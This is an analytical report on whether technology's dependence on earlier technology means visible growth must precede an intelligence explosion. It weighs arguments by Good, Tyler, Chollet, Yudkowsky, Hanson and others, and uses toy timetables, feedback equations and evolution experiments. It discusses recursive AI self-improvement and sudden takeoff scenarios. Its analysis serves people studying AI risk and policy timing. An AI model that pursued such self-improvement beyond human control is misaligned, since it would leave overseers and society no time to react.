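# Does technology's dependence on earlier technology mean that growth must come before an intelligence explosion?

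## The argument and what dependence alone establishes

Engineers cannot design a modern computer processor without computers, and manufacturers cannot build one without elaborate machinery, which other people made with older tools. Almost all technology has this cumulative dependence, meaning that people can make it only once certain earlier technologies exist. Some writers on artificial intelligence draw a conclusion about the future from this history. In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, an undated online essay, Tyler starts with the processor example and concludes that no "terribly sudden" intelligence explosion lies ahead. He argues that machines already do much of the work of designing machines, so it seems naive to expect them to take over the job all at once.

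The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one, and Good thought that an explosion of intelligence would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reads this as a repeating process in which each AI system builds a successor that is better than it is at building the next. An intelligence explosion is therefore a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines designing better machines. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, have in mind a pace at which advances that would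 otherwise take years arrive in months or less. Their co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate AI research.

Takeoff is a broader term than intelligence explosion. It means the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming influence. A takeoff is sudden if it takes far less time than society needs to react. By some definitions, an explosion need not bring a sudden takeoff. The entry *intelligence explosion* on the online forum LessWrong requires only that a machine get fast and consistent returns, over an extended period, on the work it puts into improving its own cognitive powers. It uses "hard takeoff" for a stronger version, in which the feedback produces a dramatic leap very quickly.

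Whether growth must come first affects when governments should prepare. Chan and colleagues expect progress during an explosion to outpace ordinary policymaking, so they want governments to prepare in advance. But if cumulative dependence guaranteed a run-up, meaning growth or acceleration that people can observe before the explosion begins, governments could reasonably wait for that warning before acting.

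### The argument step by step

The reasoning from dependence to growth has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every technology that people now use needed earlier technologies for its making.
2. The technologies behind an intelligence explosion will also need earlier technologies, including some that do not exist yet.
3. Acquiring the missing technologies takes time, and the process shows as growth.
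4. Therefore growth comes before an intelligence explosion.

Vinding (2020), in *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Reflections on Intelligence*, states premise 1 very generally. The newest tools have always come out of the existing set of tools, and human ingenuity is only one component of the system that makes them. On this view, machines that build machines would therefore be less of a break with the past than they appear. There is little to dispute in premise 1 itself, except in the case of the very first tools.

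Premise 2 is easier to dispute because of its last clause. Suppose that all the prerequisites of an explosion already existed. Dependence would still hold, but the required growth would have happened in the twentieth and early twenty-first centuries, and no more would be needed before the explosion. This could be true of an explosion through software alone, which would run on existing hardware. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software (data, algorithms, code and research methods) partly because a developer can use an improved AI system to work on the next one almost immediately, whereas better hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction. A software explosion may still need something nobody has invented. But anyone who claims that growth must come first, and means growth from now on, has to say what is missing, and the history of the processor doesn't show that.

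Premise 3 combines two claims. The first is that the missing pieces take time to acquire, which could mean two weeks or forty years. The second is that acquiring them has effects an outsider would recognise as growth. A laboratory that finds the last few pieces in private satisfies the first claim but perhaps not the second. So even if we grant the premises, what the argument establishes depends largely on what counts as "growth".

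### What is supposed to grow

At least four quantities can stand behind the word:

- the stock of technology, meaning the number or quality of the techniques available at a given time;
- economic output, meaning what people produce with those techniques;
- the growth rate, the proportional increase of some quantity per year, which is itself rising when there is acceleration;
- the ability of AI systems.

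New technology, growth in output and accelerating growth don't always occur together. A technique can stay in a laboratory for years, adding to the stock of technology but not to output. Output can also rise because more people adopt an old technique. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year doubles about every 23 years and becomes far richer in a few centuries, but its growth doesn't accelerate, because the rate stays the same.

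An economic boom is just as distinct from an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky (2013) insists in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the two are different theses, using the example of a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers run emulations of scanned human brains, so capital converts freely into skilled labour. The economy in that model doubles within months, but nobody in it is smarter than the smartest human now alive. Ord draws a similar distinction within AI research. Several recent models take AI systems that do research as well as a human and let only their computational efficiency improve, so that the same hardware does more and more research work. Ord calls the result a labour explosion because the models represent a growing workforce but no growth in each worker's intelligence.

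The argument from dependence often starts with the stock of technology, for which it has good evidence, and ends with a conclusion about output. Vinding makes this step explicitly. He holds that whether intelligence can explode is basically the same question as whether the economy can, because better software would soon be limited by hardware production and energy, and so by the whole economy. That may be right, but it is an extra claim about what limits AI, and the long history of using tools to make tools is not evidence for it.

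Definitions of an intelligence explosion differ over the growth rate. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines it as AI developing more advanced AI, faster and better each time, resulting in exponential growth in capabilities. Strictly, exponential growth has a constant growth rate. Chan and colleagues define the explosion as a qualitative shift away from the rapid but largely steady progress of recent years. A long period of constant proportional growth, with AI doing the work, could therefore meet the first definition but not the second. People who agreed on every measurement could still disagree about whether that growth came before an explosion or was itself the explosion.

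### Ten inventions on three timetables

The conclusion in step 4 also has weaker and stronger versions. The weakest is that something grew earlier. A stronger version is that a visible acceleration comes first. Paul Christiano's doubling criterion, which asks whether world output doubles within a four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, is roughly a test for this. The strongest version is that no sudden explosion is possible, and Tyler comes close to claiming this. A visible acceleration would not establish the strongest version, because the growth rate could climb visibly for a decade and the explosion could then take only a week.

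An example made up for this report shows that dependence sets the order of inventions but not their pace. In a chain of inventions, each one can be made only after the one before it exists. On a steady timetable, one invention arrives per decade, so the ninth arrives in year 90, the tenth in year 100, and so on. On a burst timetable, the first nine arrive in the same years, but the tenth arrives in year 91 and another ninety follow within a year, each still depending on its predecessor.

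Both timetables are consistent with the dependence, since no invention comes before its prerequisite. The two worlds have identical histories up to year 90, so an observer in that year could not tell them apart.

The example counts even more against the argument if we look at the growth rate. Measured by the number of inventions, the stock of technology doubles in the second decade, from one to two, but grows only 12.5 percent in the ninth, from eight to nine. Its growth had been slowing for most of a century when the stock jumped from ten to a hundred in a year. Technology did grow before the burst, but its growth did not accelerate.

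A visible acceleration requires a different timetable. Suppose that each invention shortens the wait for the next by a tenth, making the waits 10 years, 9 years, 8.1 years and so on. The tenth invention now arrives in year 65, after a wait of just under four years, and anyone keeping records would have seen the trend long before. If the rule continued to hold after the tenth invention, new ones would arrive about once a year around year 90 and about ten times a year around year 99.

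| Timetable | First nine inventions | Afterwards | Acceleration beforehand? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | One per decade, to year 90 | One per decade | No | No |
| Burst | One per decade, to year 90 | Tenth in year 91, ninety more within a year | No | Yes |
| Shrinking waits | Each wait a tenth shorter, to year 61 | About one a year near year 90, ten a year near year 99 | Yes | Yes, after a long run-up |

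Earlier growth is all that the three timetables have in common, so it is all that dependence establishes. Dependence determines the order of the inventions but not their dates.

Real processes can follow the burst timetable. Yudkowsky recounts how Enrico Fermi's team built the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor in a Chicago rackets court in 1942. They stacked uranium and graphite in layers, each resting on the ones below, and Fermi had calculated that the pile would become self-sustaining between layers 56 and 57. After adding layer 57, the team held the reaction down with neutron-absorbing rods, then drew one rod out in stages. At each stage the neutron level rose and flattened out, until the last pull, when it doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. Fermi knew this would happen because he understood neutrons and uranium, but someone extrapolating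 only from the earlier readings would have wrongly expected the level to flatten out again.

Yudkowsky adds that he is not arguing by analogy, and uranium proves nothing about AI. But the pile shows that something built strictly one layer at a time can still change its behavior abruptly.

### From order to pace

The argument needs a further premise that links the order of inventions to their pace if it is to establish more than earlier growth. Several premises could provide that link, and they support different conclusions.

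One possible assumption is that each improvement in tools speeds up the next by a similar proportion, as in the timetable of shrinking waits. Any fast period would then follow a slower one in which progress was already speeding up, so the acceleration would be visible, though the end could still be sudden. The assumption fails if some improvements matter far more than others.

Another premise sets a minimum time per step. If no invention can take less than a year, the ninety inventions of the burst need ninety years, so there is no burst. Premises of this type come closest to ruling out suddenness. But they limit only the number of steps in a given period, so a few very large steps could still advance AI a long way in a short time. The time from one AI system to its successor, which Ord calls the generation time, is central to his models of the explosion. He finds that earlier modelling has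 mostly neglected it.

Tyler's third link is gradual replacement. He expects machines to take over programming and design one domain at a time, while people review the machines' code less and less often as their confidence grows. By the time humans leave the process, he argues, machines will be writing most of the code anyway and progress will already be quick, so their leaving will not cause a jump. This forecast is reasonable, and his case rests mainly on it, but it does not follow from the observation that engineers need computers to design processors. One could accept that observation and still expect the last human tasks to be automated together in a single year.

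Vinding links dependence to the need for prior growth through inputs that stay slow. He argues that even a million times as many agents working on software would soon run into limits on hardware production and energy. Whether he is right depends on how much software can improve on the same hardware, which is a question about AI research in particular.

All of these premises could be true, but any of them could be false even if technology always depends on earlier technology, so dependence alone doesn't establish them. There is also reason to doubt that dependence by itself could ever count against a sudden explosion. In the process Good described, each machine depends on the one before it. An intelligence explosion, sudden or slow, would be another case of people or machines using older technology to make new technology, so it can hardly be impossible because technology always works that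 way.

### Where the explosion starts

Part of the dispute is about dates, which a definition can settle before anyone looks at evidence. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) say the explosion starts when a sufficiently qualified artificial general intelligence "turns up for work" at an AI research laboratory. They mean a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities that is also good enough to improve the design of such systems, and they count everything earlier as build-up. They grant that the term could meaningfully describe a much larger explosion that has been going on for a long time, but they prefer the narrow usage. It follows Good, as they read him, and it separates the question of what such a machine would do from whether anyone can build it.

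On this dating, growth comes before the explosion by definition, because somebody has to develop the first qualified machine and that build-up does not count as part of the explosion. Others do count it, including Tyler, who holds that the explosion is already under way. On his dating, the explosion has no sudden start in the future, also by definition, because it has already started. In the burst timetable, the explosion lasts more than ninety years if the build-up is counted and about a year if it is not. The inventions, their dates and the amount of warning the inhabitants would have had are the same either way.

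Good's paper fits the narrow usage, but it also describes a build-up. He wrote that until the ultraintelligent machine exists, the best intellectual feats would perhaps come from people and machines in very close, "symbiotic" partnership. He expected the results of such partnerships by about 1980 to attract large grants for further work. The machine would not reach the drawing board "until many people have talked big, and others have built small". He also thought it fairly probable that if a machine of ordinary human intellect were possible at some price, an ultraintelligent one would be possible for double that price. Good saw no conflict between a long, partly visible preparation and a short step from human level to far beyond it, and the ten inventions suggest he was right.

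One can get past the wording by fixing two levels of ability and asking how long it takes to get from one to the other. Loosemore and Goertzel partly do this in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*. They consider the climb from human level to roughly a hundred or a thousand times that level, by which they loosely mean AI that makes discoveries a hundred or a thousand times as fast as people do. But they decline to say how fast the climb must be, and would call even one that took a century "an explosion of sorts". The futurist Peter Bishop complained about this in his reply to the essay when it came out as a book chapter in 2012. His complaint is fair, because a claim that covers both a century and a few months cannot settle whether society would have time to react. The essay does acknowledge that governments and companies would have more time to adapt if the first such machine took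 five years to double its intelligence than if it took two months, although the underlying processes might differ rather little.

The two datings also reflect a disagreement of fact. Loosemore and Goertzel think the depth and speed of human thought limit the pace until a qualified machine arrives, so they count everything before it as "growth as usual". Tyler sees no such point, only a human share of the work that shrinks a little at a time. Chan and colleagues take a position between these. They accept that earlier technologies had feedback loops, and give the example of better chips powering better chip-design tools. They suggest that AI may differ in how much of the work of producing the next generation it takes over, so that each software advance speeds up a larger share of the research than the one before. They judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to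 trigger an explosion, but that newer systems are likely approaching it.

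## Whether tools that improve toolmaking are already an explosion

Tyler argues in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* that the explosion is already under way. Nobody has built the machine Good described, which would outdo every human at everything, so Tyler openly applies the word to something else. In his view, an explosion needs only an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm, and people together with their machines already form one. He calls this system the "man-machine symbiosis".

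His evidence comes from ordinary programming. Programmers once wrote in machine code and spent much of their time fitting programs into tiny memories. Now they write in high-level languages, while software translates their code, manages the memory, finds errors and tidies up the code without changing what it does. Programmers made that software with earlier software, so each round of tools helps them make the next.

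Tyler thinks it is a fallacy to argue that intelligence can't be exploding yet because human brains are no better than they were. Networks of people, rather than individuals, design modern machines with the help of other machines, and both the networks and the machines improve. He also doubts that machines will ever simply equal people, since a machine of "roughly human-level" ability would probably be far ahead in some fields and far behind in others. He traces the explosion back through the internet and tool use to the first animal brains. Used that broadly, the term is of little use for forecasting, because we can't infer from such a long explosion whether the next ten years will be calm.

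The software engineer Ramez Naam described companies in much the same way in 2010, in a passage that Vinding quotes. His example was the chip maker Intel, which designs its processors with large teams of people and computers. Faster chips let those computers run more sophisticated simulations, and let the design software take over more of the work of the hundreds of engineers on each chip. Naam counted Intel as a self-improving superintelligence, but he drew nearly the opposite lesson from Tyler's. Intel and Google had grown more slowly in percentage terms as they got larger, and he concluded that other forces slow growth, so a system can improve itself without runaway growth.

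Naam's evidence is slightly indirect, because a company's growth can slow when it runs out of new customers even if its chips keep improving as fast as ever. Still, Intel had a feedback loop that did not lead to an explosion, which refutes the claim that such a loop must lead to one.

Vinding adds that superhuman abilities already help to build superhuman abilities, since engineers in almost every field rely on calculations that no person could do, and that the result so far has been continued growth. He questions the assumption, found in strong versions of the explosion argument, that human programmers are the main bottleneck in building better machines. He also does not expect a single threshold of intelligence beyond which everything speeds up. He thinks progress happens in many areas at once. Better materials, for instance, let people harvest more energy, which leads to better knowledge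 and better materials.

### Civilisation as the inventor

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, made the most general version of this argument in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky quotes and answers it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chollet argued that the ability to design AI lies mostly outside any one brain, in books, computers, mathematics and other people. He concluded that civilisation as a whole, which has long been improving itself, will create superhuman AI, and that better brains would not change the character of that process. He saw similar loops in robots that make better robots, empires whose conquests fund more conquest, and personal investment. He claimed that in practice such systems improve along a straight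 line or an S-shaped curve.

Chollet had already given his reasons for expecting a straight line in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He points out that the number of scientists grew about tenfold every fifty years in the twentieth century, and that their computers improved exponentially. Yet he judges that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. He attributes this to important discoveries becoming harder to make.

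To illustrate, Chollet simulated a field with a fixed set of possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers work one after another with equal amounts of effort, and each picks the most valuable combination of remaining discoveries that this effort allows. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher's discoveries were worth 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246. Chollet calls this an exponential decline, but the three figures don't fit one well, because the second researcher achieved 39 percent of the first's total and the third achieved 79 percent of the second's. The more serious limitation is that the field starts with a finite stock of discoveries, so they must eventually run out. Chollet grants that an infinite stock would change the result, and he treats opening new fields as a search through another finite stock.

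Chollet then imagines an AI that does AI research and builds each finding into itself. Every discovery makes it work faster, but each is worth less than the one before by a constant factor. Its total knowledge and working speed both approach a ceiling while its discoveries keep shrinking, so its progress falls towards zero. Exponentially growing computing resources could keep that progress linear. Chollet concedes that progress might be exponential at first if enough big discoveries remained. This is a large concession, because an AI could far surpass human ability before stagnating. He had no data for the model and told readers to take it as something from "a random blog", though he later added a note citing a 2018 article by Collison and Nielsen in support.

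In a later podcast interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet accepts that people can accelerate any problem-solving process and that recursive self-improvement is "absolutely a real thing". He says it typically doesn't lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. The word "typically" makes this a much weaker claim than the "impossibility" in the title of his essay.

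### One bond and steady reinvestment

Yudkowsky answered this kind of argument before Naam or Chollet made it. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he argues against the claim, which he attributes to Tyler, that Moore's law is already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Moore's law is the tendency of computing power to double at a regular interval, which Yudkowsky puts at eighteen months. Tyler replied under the post that he had never said the quoted words but would happily defend a similar claim.

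The post opens with a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. He buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and he spends the $500 too. He has used his earnings to raise his earnings, so in a sense he has a loop, but his income only rises to $100,500 and stays there.

Suppose instead that he holds $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent interest and reinvests 80 percent of the interest every year. His wealth y then follows dy/dt = 0.8 × 0.05 × y. It grows by 4 percent a year, so it doubles in less than eighteen years and doubles again in the same time. Steady reinvestment makes his wealth grow exponentially, whereas the single purchase only made its linear growth slightly faster.

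Yudkowsky tests for the difference by imagining that the friend finds $10,000. If he buys $100 of bonds a year regardless, the windfall hardly affects his later earnings. If he always invests half of any money he finds, the windfall raises them noticeably. Someone who invests only a thousandth of his income also has a feedback loop, but it is so weak that any stronger loop would soon overtake it. The test measures feedback strength, which in toolmaking is how much a given improvement in tools speeds up the next one.

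An optimising compiler is a clear example of a software tool that can speed itself up only once. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for the machine, and an optimising compiler also makes the resulting program run faster. Engineers can run such a compiler on its own code to make it faster, but repeating the process brings no further improvement.

### Intel's engineers with other people's computers

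Yudkowsky then applied the test to chips. He asked how much the pace of Moore's law would change if Intel's engineers had to design the next generation on computers from 1998, or if they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could use the speed without learning how the computers were built. He guessed that chips would double in power every nineteen months instead of every eighteen with the old computers, and every seventeen with the new ones. He thought Intel spent little on computing compared with salaries and factories, so computing was probably not what held its engineers back. He had never worked at Intel, and he invited anyone who had to correct him.

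The guess implies a very weak feedback loop. Ten years of Moore's law is between six and seven doublings, so the engineers in the sealed-box case get computers about a hundred times as fast but make progress only 6 percent faster. That is just under 1 percent per doubling if the gain is spread evenly.

A commenter called GenericThinker objected that Intel could not simulate its newest research chips on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that a cluster of old computers could do it, at a cost Intel would barely notice. Jed, a former Intel employee who had spent two years in manufacturing process development, sided with GenericThinker. He explained that a chip's slowest signal paths limit its speed. Engineers find those paths by simulating the physics, and better simulations let them use smaller safety margins. He said a cluster could not generally replace faster processors, because few people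 could write software that ran well on many processors at once. In his experience, more computing power sped up progress, probably almost proportionally.

When another participant asked for an estimate, Jed considered chip design separately from development of the manufacturing process. He estimated that computers from ten years ahead would let engineers get through a design cycle hundreds of times faster. Developing the manufacturing process takes physical experiments, many of which would go no faster, so he cautiously assumed no gain there. Because that process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, Intel would have used the extra computing power to try much more radical designs, but could not have packed in more transistors.

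Jed's answer weakens Yudkowsky's reasoning more than it weakens his number. Computing power clearly limited chip designers. But if Moore's law means the number of transistors on a chip, as it originally did, its pace would hardly have changed under Jed's cautious assumption. Jed added that the curve would get a lot steeper if better computers also sped up process development, though he called that a very big "if".

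Tyler objected instead that Yudkowsky had done "the wrong sum". He granted that Intel's chips have only minor direct effects on productivity inside Intel, but said they also help people all over the world who write the software, design the monitors and create the online resources that Intel's engineers use. The objection is fair, because Tyler's claim concerns a whole civilisation. Testing it would mean replacing every computer on Earth, which would surely slow Intel down by more than a month per doubling, though nobody in the discussion guessed how much more.

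There is some historical evidence on whether the wider loop was strong enough to sustain Moore's law. *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*, an online digest of a sceptical argument, cites an estimate by Bloom and colleagues (2020) that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up the pace only by using far more capital and labour, even though its researchers had better computers every year and benefited from the advances those computers made possible in other fields. Better computers may have helped a great deal, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty of the research.

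Tyler's processor example is about removing computers altogether, so it does not show that computers twice as fast would double Intel's progress, or even raise it by a tenth. Once everyone has an indispensable tool, improving it may speed up further improvements only slightly.

### Researchers who run on their own chips

For contrast, Yudkowsky describes the strongest loop he can. He starts from ordinary Moore's law, in which computing speed s grows exponentially with time t, or s = e^t in suitable units. Human researchers think at a constant speed, so each calendar year gives them one year of thinking. Chips may therefore improve exponentially with calendar time or with the time researchers spend thinking and experimenting, and the historical record fits both hypotheses equally well. Yudkowsky prefers the second because research causes the improvement.

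Now suppose that the researchers are emulated human minds running on the chips they design. Let y be the total thinking time they have had. The speed of their chips is e^y, and this is also the rate at which they gain further thinking time, so

dy/dt = e^y.

Dividing both sides by e^y and integrating gives e^(−y) = C − t, where the constant C depends on the starting point. So y = −ln(C − t), which becomes infinite when t reaches C. This finite-time singularity is a sign that the equation must fail before then. Yudkowsky agrees that nobody can do infinite computation in a finite time.

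The same result is easier to see in months. The first doubling takes eighteen months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so their next eighteen months of work take nine calendar months, and the doublings after that take 4.5 months, 2.25 months and so on. The total never exceeds 36 months, however many doublings we add. This assumes that the researchers move to new chips only after each full doubling. If they gain from every small improvement immediately, as in the equation, the limit is about 26 months.

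In this scenario, if the researchers unexpectedly received chips from six doublings ahead, they would think and make progress 64 times as fast. They would also get past obstacles sooner. Suppose that Moore's law would have stalled in the ordinary world from 2020 to 2030, and that the emulated researchers began with chips as fast as those of 2008. By the time they reached the stall, they would be thinking 256 times as fast as when they began, and would finish the ten years of work in about two weeks.

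Yudkowsky says this scenario is not "the tiniest bit realistic". It requires robots and sensors to speed up along with the researchers, and the factories, customers and investors to live on the chips too. It ignores that cheaper computing could let employers run more researchers or pay extra for faster ones. Someone would also try to make the emulated minds more intelligent. He thinks this is the important part of an intelligence explosion, since no chimpanzee could do a human's work just by having more time. The scenario also doesn't explain how a civilisation came to run on chips.

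Some of these omissions make the scenario too slow, but the assumption about factories makes it too fast. That assumption matters most because it removes the part of the work that Jed had said computers could not speed up. Another commenter observed that chip factories are so expensive, and Intel so embedded in the world economy, that faster design would help only so much even if the engineers ran on their own hardware. The equation describes what a very strong loop would do, not whether AI research could become one. The record of Moore's law can't settle that question, since both of Yudkowsky's hypotheses fit it.

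### Loops that do not accelerate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the 2008 post with comments by Robin Hanson, who made a more general objection. If "recursive" means accelerating growth, he argued, nobody knows in advance which systems are recursive. If it means a loop of factors that each encourage the next, such loops are common, but some produce no acceleration. He also found the model extremely stark because it lacked the usual parts of even the simplest standard growth models.

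Hanson wrote that tools help to improve other tools, often in cycles, and that a set of tools can improve very quickly together when the cycles are short and the help is strong. He added that these bursts of mutual improvement usually end soon, and that no more than three in human history have had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would help its makers build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson argued that a tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come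 from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky attributed the failure to weak feedback, because each improvement to the tools helped the team too little to produce many more.

Both explanations fit the facts, but they lead to different expectations about AI. A small AI project would lack Hanson's large community, just as Engelbart did, whereas an AI that could rewrite its own thinking might avoid the weak feedback. One failed project from the 1960s isn't enough evidence to decide between the two explanations.

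In reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky defined recursion mathematically. It changes a process that depends on time, y = F(t), into one whose speed depends on its own output, dy/dt = F(y). The result depends on F, and he accepted that most AIs would not take off. He wrote that the loop can stay stuck for a billion years if the output of F is flat or bounded. Another of his examples was dy/dt = log y. An essay published by CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, uses the same equation for a machine whose rate of improvement grows only with the logarithm of its intelligence. After time T, its intelligence has grown roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line. A machine can therefore improve itself indefinitely without an intelligence explosion.

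Hanson still wanted to know where Yudkowsky drew the line between a "tremendous" influence and a merely "fractional" one. He got no general answer, and the Intel guess shows why one is hard to give. If every doubling shortened the wait for the next by just under 1 percent, forever, all the waits would add up to about 175 years, so even this weak feedback would in theory end in a singularity. But a slight increase in the difficulty of each step would cancel the gain, and chip research became much harder. The strength of the feedback therefore means little until we compare it with how fast the problem gets harder.

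### Faster brains and faster computers

Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet rests on the same distinction. He agrees that the world is full of recursive self-improvement if the term means any process with a positive feedback loop. But neutrons in a nuclear weapon also multiply through a positive feedback loop, much faster than an empire expands. He thinks Chollet's argument has the form "precedented, therefore harmless". By the same reasoning, a supernova would be nothing to worry about because society has learned to live with hydrogen bombs.

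Yudkowsky disagrees most sharply with Chollet's claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. He suggests that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times as fast on the same computers, progress might be fifty times as fast rather than a thousand, because the researchers would have to make do with smaller experiments. He would expect progress to speed up by a factor of five at most if the computers became a thousand times as fast instead.

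These figures can go beside those from 2008 if we spread each one evenly over the doublings involved:

| What becomes faster | By how much | Pace of progress | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's computers | About 100 times | 6 percent faster | Just under 1 percent |
| AI researchers' computers | 1,000 times | At most 5 times as fast | At most 18 percent |
| AI researchers' brains | 1,000 times | 50 times as fast | 48 percent |
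| A whole economy running on its own chips | 64 times | 64 times as fast | 100 percent |

The first three rows are one man's guesses and the last follows from the assumptions of his model, so the table is evidence only of what he believes. But it shows where the disagreement lies. Chollet would have to put the third row close to zero, which is hard to believe, because somebody has to think of the experiments and write the code. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that faster thinking would speed up research by the same factor.

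Chollet also held that no single AI could build a better AI, because only civilisation as a whole can do that. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, and surpassed everything that generations of human players had worked out. This refutes any general rule that one system can't outdo an accumulated culture, but it is weaker evidence about AI research. In Go, the rules are known exactly and the winner is clear at once, whereas researchers have to train a new AI design to find out whether it works.

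Chollet and Yudkowsky are partly discussing different measures of progress. Chollet wrote that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor, and Yudkowsky is right that a graph of world output refutes this. But Chollet's main evidence concerned scientific understanding, where Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent progress has been no better than linear. He blames human bureaucracies and doubts that a single, unified AI would have the same trouble, but he gives no evidence for that in his reply.

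### A start at the fringe

Tyler later said on an online forum that an explosion would arise gradually from economies and industries that already improve themselves. He called the idea that it will start suddenly with the invention of some machine "genuinely dud". Another participant thought an explosion could still come from either the self-improving economy or "a fringe of this process". Tyler replied that his point was about history, not futurism, and the other participant agreed.

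The historical argument does not rule out an intelligence explosion that starts suddenly in a small part of the economy, because feedback can be strong there and weak everywhere else. A few thousand AI systems doing AI research would be a tiny part of the world economy, but their feedback could grow much stronger while feedback in the wider economy stayed as weak as ever. They would still depend on that economy for chips and electricity, which might or might not hold them back in time.

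Tyler, Naam, Vinding and Chollet are right that technology has long helped to improve itself without the sudden leap that many people imagine. Yudkowsky is also right that we can infer very little from this about what a stronger feedback loop would do. None of them had measured how strong the loop was.

By 2026 the argument had largely moved on to that question. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee, distinguishes "weak" from "strong" recursion. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, now estimates that the loop in AI research would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that the research organisation METR estimated, with substantial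 uncertainty, that Anthropic's models had improved in one year by as much as they previously would have in two, mostly thanks to help from AI.

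## Whether complex technologies need useful simpler ones first

Besides the strength of the feedback, usefulness could also link the order of inventions to their pace. Perhaps people can reach a complex technology only through simpler ones that are useful in themselves. People would then start using each one as it arrived, and weaker machines would change the economy for years before an intelligence explosion.

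Complex technologies can depend on simpler ones without the simpler ones being useful first, because a prerequisite can be worthless until the thing it leads to exists. Half a bridge has to be built before a whole one, but nobody can drive across it. Two computer experiments give some idea of how far invention gets when the intermediate steps bring no reward.

### Circuits made from circuits

In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, Arthur and Polak (2004) had a computer invent logic circuits by trial and error. A logic circuit turns inputs of 0 or 1 into outputs of 0 or 1. In most runs the computer began with only the NAND gate, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Arthur and Polak also supplied a list of "needs", or functions a circuit might perform, from simple negation to adding two eight-bit numbers.

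At each step, the computer picked between 2 and 12 existing circuits, wired them together at random and checked the result against the list of needs. It kept a new circuit if it came closer to meeting a need than any earlier circuit, or did the same job with fewer parts. Later circuits could then use it as a component.

The search was fastest when Arthur and Polak shortened the list to functions they thought would help build adders. An eight-bit adder then appeared within 64,000 steps, whereas some runs with the longer list needed more than 675,000 steps to find even a four-bit one. The search could not have found the eight-bit adder by luck alone, since more than 10^177,554 functions have the same number of inputs and outputs.

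They then removed one goal from the short list, the full adder, which adds two bits and a bit carried over from the previous column. Without that goal, the computer did not find even a two-bit adder in a million steps.

However, the intermediate circuits did not have to be usable. One of them, labelled TECH-712, got the two high-order bits of a two-bit sum right but the lowest bit wrong, so it could not be used for arithmetic. The program kept it as a near miss and later made a working adder by attaching parts that corrected the error.

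The inventions also came unevenly, slowly at first and then in clusters whenever the computer found an especially useful component. For instance, soon after it found a circuit for OR, it found versions with more inputs. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) reports a more extreme pattern in a mathematical model where any group of existing items can give rise to a new one. The model has a long period of little growth, then a sudden explosion. So even an unbroken chain of useful steps may not look gradual.

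Adders may also differ from other technologies. A large adder is mostly a repeated pattern of smaller ones, so the smaller ones are natural intermediate steps. When Arthur and Polak replaced their intermediate goals with random functions of the same size, the search did worse. Nobody knows whether general intelligence is built from simpler abilities the way a large adder is built from smaller ones.

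### Programs that evolve

Arthur and Polak compare their result with one from biology. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues bred digital organisms, short computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. The ancestor was 50 instructions long and could copy itself but could not perform any logic functions. Any descendant that evolved one of nine logic functions received extra processing time, and so reproduced faster. The easiest functions doubled an organism's processing time, while the hardest, EQU, which tests whether two inputs are equal, multiplied it by 32.

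Each population started with 3,600 identical organisms and ran for the equivalent of nearly 16,000 generations of the ancestor. Lenski and colleagues varied which functions earned a reward:

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46 percent) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34 percent) |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

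Chance could explain the difference between the first two rows, but not the zero in the last row. A lack of attempts doesn't explain the zero either, because the populations in that row had smaller genomes and bred faster. They tried about 21 million genotypes each on average, compared with 12 million where every function earned a reward.

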